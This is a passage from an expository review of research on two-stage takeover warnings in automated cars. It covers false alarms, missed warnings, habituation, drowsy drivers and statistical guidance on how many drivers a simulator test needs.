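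It matters whether drivers can see why the car alerted them. Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016), in *Cooperative warning systems*, tested this with 80 people driving manually in a simulator. Each driver met 12 hidden hazards, such as a cyclist emerging from behind parked cars. Twenty drivers got no warnings. The others got a picture in the head-up display, with or without a soft tone, two seconds before they would have had to brake hard.

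Some groups also received eight needless warnings, so only 60% of their warnings were genuine. Some of these groups got false alarms, with nothing there, while others got unnecessary alarms with a visible cause, such as a pedestrian standing at the kerb. The table shows how often drivers had a near miss, meaning they came within a second of reaching the other road user.

| Warnings | Near misses with a picture only | Near misses with a picture and a tone |
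|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 7 of 120 (6%) | 14 of 120 (12%) |
| 60% genuine, the rest with no visible cause | 11 of 120 (9%) | 23 of 119 (19%) |
| 60% genuine, the rest with a visible cause | 19 of 120 (16%) | 1 of 120 (1%) |

With the tone, false alarms led to significantly more near misses than a fully reliable system did. They also delayed braking by 0.13 seconds compared with the average for all drivers who heard the tone. Unnecessary alarms with a visible cause did neither, and drivers who received them braked 0.14 seconds earlier than average. With the picture alone, reliability made no significant difference. Each of these groups had only ten drivers, so the exact percentages are not very informative.

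Even the worst system was far better than none. Drivers without warnings had near misses in 186 of 240 encounters, or 78%.

Naujoks and colleagues recommend making early warnings less urgent, because false alarms did harm only when the tone was added. This supports a gentle first warning, but designers should keep the sound. The drivers in this experiment were already watching the road and could see the head-up display, whereas a Level 3 driver watching a film might miss a silent visual warning.

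Other evidence on visible causes is mixed. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee also found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while understandable alarms did not. But Naujoks and colleagues cite an experiment by Cotté and colleagues in which both kinds of alarm reduced compliance.

*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) tested something closer to a monitoring request. In a moving simulator, 34 volunteers spent 32 minutes on a motorway in an automated car that issued 16 notices of reduced confidence. The researchers varied how often a real failure followed a notice, whether the driver could see why the car drifted, and whether it drifted towards a busy lane or a wide shoulder.

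In one exploratory study, drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began when most notices were needless and they could not see the cause. Some also responded later in these conditions. Fewer responses were late when a failure followed every notice. Drivers found the notices useful and acceptable in all conditions, so a survey alone would not have revealed the problem. The study had only about four drivers in each of its eight combinations of conditions.

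Video of the crossing experiment suggests that preparation can fade quickly. At the third crossing, none of the four drivers who had not yet needed to take over moved a foot towards the brake, while all four who had already taken over twice did. This may matter for safety because, at the second takeover, drivers with a foot hovering over the brake pressed it after 1.20 seconds on average, compared with 2.00 seconds for those whose feet were far from the pedals. More cautious people may be both better prepared and quicker, so foot position may not explain the whole difference.

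### How many needless warnings a driver would get

In the crossing experiment, 40% of monitoring requests led to a takeover request. On real roads, the share could be much lower. Suppose a commuter passes 20 flagged places a week, and each has the same chance, *p*, of requiring a takeover. On average, the number of needless warnings before the first takeover is:

(1 − p) ÷ p

The chance that *n* warnings in a row lead nowhere is:

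(1 − p)ⁿ

| | 40% lead to a takeover request | 10% lead to a takeover request |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover requests per week | 8 | 2 |
| Needless first warnings per week | 12 | 18 |
| Needless warnings before the first takeover, on average | 1.5 | 9 |
| Chance that five in a row lead nowhere | 8% | 59% |
| Chance of a whole week without a takeover request | under 0.01% | 12% |

At 10%, long runs of needless warnings are normal. But the evidence that drivers comply with monitoring requests comes from an analysis by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, whose drivers had received at most two needless requests in a row. Participants in an experiment also expect something to happen eventually, so they may become more alert after two uneventful crossings, whereas a commuter would probably become less alert.

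Kass reports in *Unnecessary alarms* that about half of the alarms from conventional forward collision systems in everyday driving are unnecessary. Because those systems react to a vehicle or object they have detected, a first warning based only on a map would presumably be unnecessary more often.

In the earlier comparison of burdens, monitoring requests do best when few of them lead to a takeover, but drivers are also most likely to ignore them then. A designer could set a minimum for *p* and stop flagging places below it. Takeovers at those places would then come without an early alert, so the choice depends on how dangerous that would be.

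Naming the cause in a takeover request would help drivers see the request as unnecessary rather than false. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also suggest training and education.

### When the second warning is missing or false

No warning design can help with a hazard the car does not recognise. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, and Dresden University of Technology tested such "silent alarms" on a closed track (DEKRA, *Automated driving*, 2022). In the test, 36 people rode in an automated car at up to 50 km/h. One group watched the road, and the other did a visually demanding task on a tablet.

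After several uneventful laps, the experimenter triggered four events. In one, the car requested a takeover for no reason. In the other three, it made a mistake without warning: it drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted slowly towards the opposite lane, or swerved to avoid a nonexistent obstacle. The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver did the right thing before the point of a potential collision.

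Everyone took over successfully after the false request. According to TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), when no warning came, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed in the tablet group, depending on the event, compared with 24% to 61% in the group watching the road.

The watching group is more relevant to two-stage warnings, because a first warning is supposed to get drivers to watch the road. This group failed much more often than drivers in the crossing experiment, where 3 of 38 hit the pedestrians after a monitoring request with no takeover request. The two results are hard to compare, but drivers in the crossing experiment knew from the monitoring request when to expect trouble, and pedestrians in the road are an obvious danger. Drivers on the German track had no such cue. The watching group failed most often at the stop sign, where they had to notice that the car was not braking when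 it should.

DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports even worse results from a follow-up. The 49 participants believed their car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering it with a joystick behind a partition. Participants read, answered emails or did something else of their choice. When the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without a warning, none took control both safely and in time. Six took over slightly late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 acted too late or not at all. Most did not seem to notice the danger, and their heart rates changed little.

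DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, similarly concluded from a meta-analysis and a simulator study that activities other than driving reduce the safety of takeovers most when drivers have to recognise for themselves that they need to take over.

Misses can be especially dangerous when they are rare. Mahr (2010) explains that false alarms make people slower to respond to an alert, whereas a system that seldom misses anything leads people to stop checking for themselves. Better sensors therefore prevent most accidents caused by misses but may leave drivers less ready for the rest.

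False requests did much less harm than missing ones on the German track, and they did not make participants less attentive. In the 2024 study, participants received one request during about half an hour of automated driving, either with no apparent cause or with a "sensor malfunction" message. Afterwards, they spent about 44% of their time looking at the traffic and the car's controls, up from 35%, and the increase was similar with and without the message. A single false request may remind people that the car is fallible, while the cry-wolf effect, in which people start to ignore warnings, takes repeated false alarms.

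DEKRA's traffic psychologist Thomas Wagner argues that approved systems must never rely on the driver to take over suddenly. By that standard, a monitoring request cannot replace the car's ability to stop itself. Where the driver shares responsibility, the request should not suggest that another alert is sure to follow. "Watch the crossing and brake if you need to" might avoid this better than "please monitor", though researchers would have to test it.

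### When repetition dulls the signal

Drivers can also get used to warnings that are always genuine. In *Investigating the Influence of Takeover Request Warning Methods on Driver Tension* (Fukuzawa, Watanuki and Kaede, 2025), 12 young men each received eight takeover requests in a simulated motorway jam. Between requests, they tapped numbers on a small screen. Each request combined a sound, a message and an indicator light, in weak or strong versions. The strong sound was higher and louder, and the strong visual signals were red and flashed faster.

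Participants reported feeling significantly less tense from the third request onwards when every request was weak. When the researchers varied the strength of individual signals, or made the third and sixth requests strong, the drop was not significant until the fifth request. The strong requests kept tension from falling significantly when they were used.

These results concern drivers' feelings. Skin conductance, a physical sign of arousal, did not change significantly over the eight requests, and every takeover succeeded. A driver who feels calmer after a few handovers may just have learned what to do. A commuter who leaves the motorway twice a day would get eight requests in four days, so the experiment is too short to show what happens after a year.

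Fukuzawa and colleagues suggest varying the warnings to delay habituation. In a two-stage design, this could make the first and second warnings harder to tell apart. It would be safer to keep each signal constant and reserve the strong one for the second warning, so that drivers don't hear it when they only need to look up.

### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

Level 3 drivers are not allowed to sleep, but some will. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* shows how much time they might need to take over. Its 24 participants had slept for about four hours the night before. In three simulated drives, they lay back at 45 degrees and had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap. The car then raised the backrest and gave them 30 seconds to take over. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five, after which the car stopped.

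Participants took 16.4 seconds on average to switch off the automation, with a standard deviation of 6.4 seconds. Two standard deviations above the average is 29.2 seconds, almost all the time available. A car that began its minimum risk manoeuvre after the legal minimum of 10 seconds would often begin stopping before drivers like these had responded.

Participants could take over before they were fully awake. In 37 drives, the request woke them from sleep deeper than the lightest stage, and they then made more driving errors than when they had already been awake. For 30 seconds after they took over, their brains showed more slow-wave activity, a sign of low arousal. Their hearts also beat about 10 times a minute faster during this period, probably from stress. Heart-rate readings could therefore suggest that a driver is alert when the driver is still thinking slowly.

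The researchers advise against waking people from deeper sleep to drive. A driver who is woken from it should have time to recover before taking control. In this experiment, the difference in slow-wave activity was no longer significant 30 to 60 seconds after the takeover, which suggests that a first warning should wake the driver at least a minute before the second. Even a minute may be too little, since aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty.

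A planned takeover can allow for this, but a few soft beeps may not wake the driver. If driver monitoring detects closed eyes, the first warning should continue and grow stronger until the driver is awake. Ideally, the car would detect drowsiness earlier and alert drivers before they fall asleep. For an unexpected hazard, even a first warning 12 seconds ahead would come too late for the average participant in this experiment, so the car would have to stop or avoid the hazard by itself.

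## How to test a two-stage warning before it is used

A test can reveal a warning's weaknesses only if it includes the situations that cause them. If the same hazard follows the same two warnings every time, drivers have no chance to ignore a needless first warning or to wait for a second one that never comes. The tester therefore has to choose the situations first, then the measures, course, drivers and place.

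### Five conditions

The pedestrian crossing used by Lu and colleagues makes a convenient example, with warnings 12 and 5 seconds before the car reaches it.

| Condition | 12 s before | 5 s before | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two warnings | Monitoring request | Takeover request | Yes |
| Late single request | Nothing | Takeover request | Yes |
| Early single request | Takeover request | Nothing | At some crossings |
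| Needless first warning | Monitoring request | Nothing | No |
| Missing second warning | Monitoring request | Nothing | Yes |

Comparing a two-stage warning with a late single request measures the total gain from earlier notice and from splitting the warning. Comparing an early single request with the late one measures the gain from earlier notice alone, and comparing the two-stage warning with the early single request measures the gain from splitting. Lu and colleagues tested every condition in the table except the early single request.

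The early request should name the same cause as the two warnings and state how long the driver has. Otherwise, any difference in the results could be due to one message being clearer. A driver who obeys the early request will already be driving when the pedestrians appear, so the tester should time braking from when they appear. The test also needs crossings without pedestrians, so that the tester can count needless takeovers.

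A needless first warning tests whether drivers brake without cause and whether they keep watching until the car cancels the request. Leaving out the second warning shows how much drivers depend on it. The first three conditions matter most for a planned motorway exit. A needless first warning would be rare there, though a change of route might cause one. Leaving out the second warning would mainly test whether the car can stop safely by itself.

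Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, recommends adding a baseline in which people drive manually past the same hazard. Without this baseline, a crash might only mean that no driver could have avoided it.

The trial that omits the second warning should come last, because the omission may change how much drivers trust the system in later trials. But if every driver has this trial last, as in the crossing experiment, practice and tiredness also affect the result. A tester can avoid this by randomly assigning half the drivers to get both warnings at the final hazard and half to get only the first.

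### What to record

The tester should log when the early alert starts, when the action alert starts and when the hazard becomes visible, and time the driver's responses from each. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, timing ended when the driver pressed a "takeover" button. A tester who uses a button should also record the first steering or braking input, so that the result can be compared with studies that time those actions.

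Pipkorn studied 30 people on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself. After 72% of takeover requests, they looked first at the instrument panel, where the request appeared. A few (5%) switched the automation off without having looked ahead. For the first 15 seconds after the request, drivers watched the road less than in manual driving. A test should therefore record the share of time spent looking ahead, from the first warning until at least 15 seconds after the second.

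The tester should measure the hardest braking, the minimum time to collision, and how much the car weaves in the ten seconds after it passes the obstacle. Pipkorn warns that single values can mislead. A sudden shift in lane position just after the automation switches off may only mean that the driver has taken hold of the wheel, so the tester should also examine the car's whole path.

A questionnaire after each takeover is a poor way to find out what drivers learned between the two warnings. Zhang and colleagues used one, and acknowledge that it covered the whole takeover, relied on memory and may have reflected how well the manoeuvre went. The tester could instead stop the simulator at the second warning and ask the driver where the other cars are. This would require some extra drives, because a drive stopped at that point cannot also show how the driver takes over.

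Another method, which does not require a pause, is to ask drivers to say "left" or "right" as soon as they have decided which way to avoid an obstacle, as Othersen and colleagues did. In a two-stage test, a driver who correctly names the free lane before the second warning has clearly used the interval. The task may itself prompt drivers to look around, so some drivers should be tested without the task.

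### Starting from the PADA-AD test

In *PADA-AD Test*, Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) describe a standard simulator test they developed for the German car industry, so testers do not have to design the whole course themselves. PADA-AD stands for perception, awareness, decision and action in automated driving.

The course takes about 15 minutes and consists of 12 sections of three-lane motorway, each 2 km long. In each section, the car drives itself at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds while the driver picks out the largest circle on a low-mounted screen. When the car then requests a takeover, any obstacle appears 221 metres ahead, 8 seconds away at that speed, and any traffic behind appears in the mirrors. Neither is visible earlier, so a driver who glances up from the screen before the request gains no advantage.

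Eight sections require a lane change. In four of these, the driver has to cross two lanes, and in four, a faster car behind forces the driver to brake before moving over. The other four sections need no lane change, so that drivers don't learn to swerve every time. After each takeover, drivers rate how critical it was from 0 to 10.

Schömig and colleagues refined the test in five studies:

| Drivers | What they compared | Main result |
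|---|---|---|
| 6 | Urgent and soft takeover sounds | Slower reactions to the soft sound; the noise of traffic gave away when to brake |
| 10 | The same sounds on an improved course | Slower reactions to the soft sound again; less needless braking |
| 20 | With and without a light in the mirror that warned of traffic behind | Faster takeovers with the light when there was traffic, but no better manoeuvres |
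| 20 | 8 s and 5.5 s of notice, using the 8 s results from the previous study | More collisions at 5.5 s, as drivers acted before they understood the scene |
| 30 | A monitoring request, warnings for looking away, or neither, at Level 2 | No statistically significant differences |

These studies show that the test can detect differences between warnings, but not that a good score predicts few crashes on the road. Schömig and colleagues intend the test for development rather than final approval.

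The last study came closest to testing a two-stage warning, but no takeover request followed its monitoring request. Each group had only ten drivers, and the drivers varied widely in how they glanced at the road. A study with groups that small can reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations, so the result does not show that the monitoring request was useless.

The course needs changes to suit a two-stage warning. The surrounding traffic should appear no later than the first warning. Otherwise, drivers who look up at the first warning will see an empty road and learn nothing. The hazard should appear when it would in real driving. For example, a pedestrian may step out late, but an exit should be visible from a distance.

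The test sections also need to be longer. At 100 km/h, a car travels 1.9 km during a one-minute interval followed by 8 seconds' notice, but the PADA-AD obstacle is 1.5 km from the start of its section. UN Regulation No. 157 requires at least 13.5 seconds after the second warning for a planned exit, which adds distance.

The standard instructions tell drivers to do the circle task throughout the automated drive. A two-stage test must let them stop at the first warning, but should give them a reason to continue, such as the payments in the Japanese AIST experiment. The tester also has to add first warnings that are not followed by a takeover request, because even the four sections without a lane change include a request.

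### Who should drive, and how often

Many takeover experiments have used a narrow range of people. In the crossing experiment, 35 of the 41 participants were men, and the average age was under 30. Pipkorn's participants all worked for Volvo Cars. Schömig and colleagues recommend equal numbers of men and women, spread evenly across four age groups from 18 to over 55.

Older drivers may see less well and switch tasks more slowly, but ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020) notes that studies disagree on whether they take over control less well. Drivers of the same age also differ widely. ISO suggests asking participants what they already know about automated driving systems, since they may have mistaken ideas from the news or a car dealer. The tester should run separate trials with drowsy drivers and with people who cannot hear the warnings.

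The first takeover is worth analysing separately because it shows how a new owner might respond. By the twelfth, a PADA-AD driver has had a request roughly every minute and is expecting another. ISO reports that a little experience helps drivers understand a system, while long experience with few takeovers can lead them to trust it too much. Frequent takeovers can reduce trust, which may improve responses but make people stop using the automation.

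Some participants should return for repeat sessions over several weeks. If one early alert in ten leads to a takeover on the road, the test should use the same ratio, even though that makes the test much longer. Lu and colleagues suggest varying the ratio to see how it affects trust.

### Simulator, test track and public road

A simulator is a good place to start because the tester can repeat a dangerous event exactly without hurting anyone. According to Pipkorn, simulators can show which of two conditions produces the larger response, but often not how large the response or the difference is. People may take more risks when they know a crash is harmless, and a simulator that does not move gives them no feeling of braking. ISO adds that drivers become drowsy faster in simulators than on roads.

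On a test track, drivers brake and steer a real car. In Pipkorn's track experiments, a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car, so participants believed it was driving itself. In one event, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a bag or an inflatable car. Of the drivers who had been supervising the automation and got no alert, 28% hit the object. Nobody hit it after a single takeover request given 9 or 18 seconds ahead, before the object was visible.

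Many simulator experiments give the takeover request only when the hazard appears, so drivers must put their things down and avoid a crash at the same time. The drivers in Pipkorn's study had 6 or 15 seconds to get ready first, which may explain their better results as much as the use of a real car does.

A trial on public roads shows how drivers respond to the warnings in ordinary traffic, although testers cannot stage a near-crash there. In Pipkorn's road study, all participants switched the automation off within 10 seconds of the request. A road trial can also measure how often no takeover is needed after a first warning, whereas in a simulator the tester sets that rate in advance.

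None of these settings can cover every combination of driver, traffic and hazard. McDonald and colleagues recommend computer models of drivers, which can simulate huge numbers of takeovers quickly. The results depend on how accurately the model represents human behaviour, so it would need data on what drivers do between the two warnings.

### How many drivers are enough

The number depends on whether the tester wants to measure braking or crashes. In the crossing experiment, 38 drivers braked 0.44 seconds sooner on average with two warnings. The paired *t* value, which compares each driver with themselves, was 4.53. Dividing it by the square root of the number of drivers gives the standardised effect:

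d = 4.53 ÷ √38 = 0.73

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of drivers is:

n = 7.85 ÷ d² + 2 = 17

But 0.44 seconds is the total gain. If splitting the warning accounts for half of it, the test needs many more drivers to detect the effect, especially if each one tries only one design.

| Gain in braking time | Each driver tries both designs | Separate groups |
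|---|---|---|
| 0.44 s | 17 drivers | about 31 per group |
| 0.22 s | about 60 drivers | about 118 per group |

Comparing crash rates requires far more drivers because crashes are rare. When the second warning was missing, 3 of the 38 drivers (8%) hit the pedestrians, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 21%. A tester would need about 550 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 8% to 4%.

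A test without crashes also leaves considerable doubt. Zhang and colleagues recorded none in 128 takeovers. With 95% confidence, the highest crash rate consistent with that result is:

1 − 0.05^(1/128) = 2.3%

This assumes 128 independent trials, but the trials came from 32 drivers who each took over four times. If a driver who copes once always copes, there are effectively only 32 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 9%. The true limit probably lies between the two percentages.

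| Crash rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Independent takeovers needed, without a crash |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 |

A single crash would raise the first figure from 299 to 473. These rates also apply only to the staged hazard. To estimate crashes on real roads, the tester would need to know how often such hazards occur there, which a simulator cannot measure.

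A simulator study with 20 to 60 drivers can show which of two designs is better if the difference is fairly large, and can expose confusing wording or a badly timed interval. It can also justify rejecting a design, since even three crashes among 38 drivers are too many. But no study of that size can show that crashes will be rare, even if every driver avoids the hazard.
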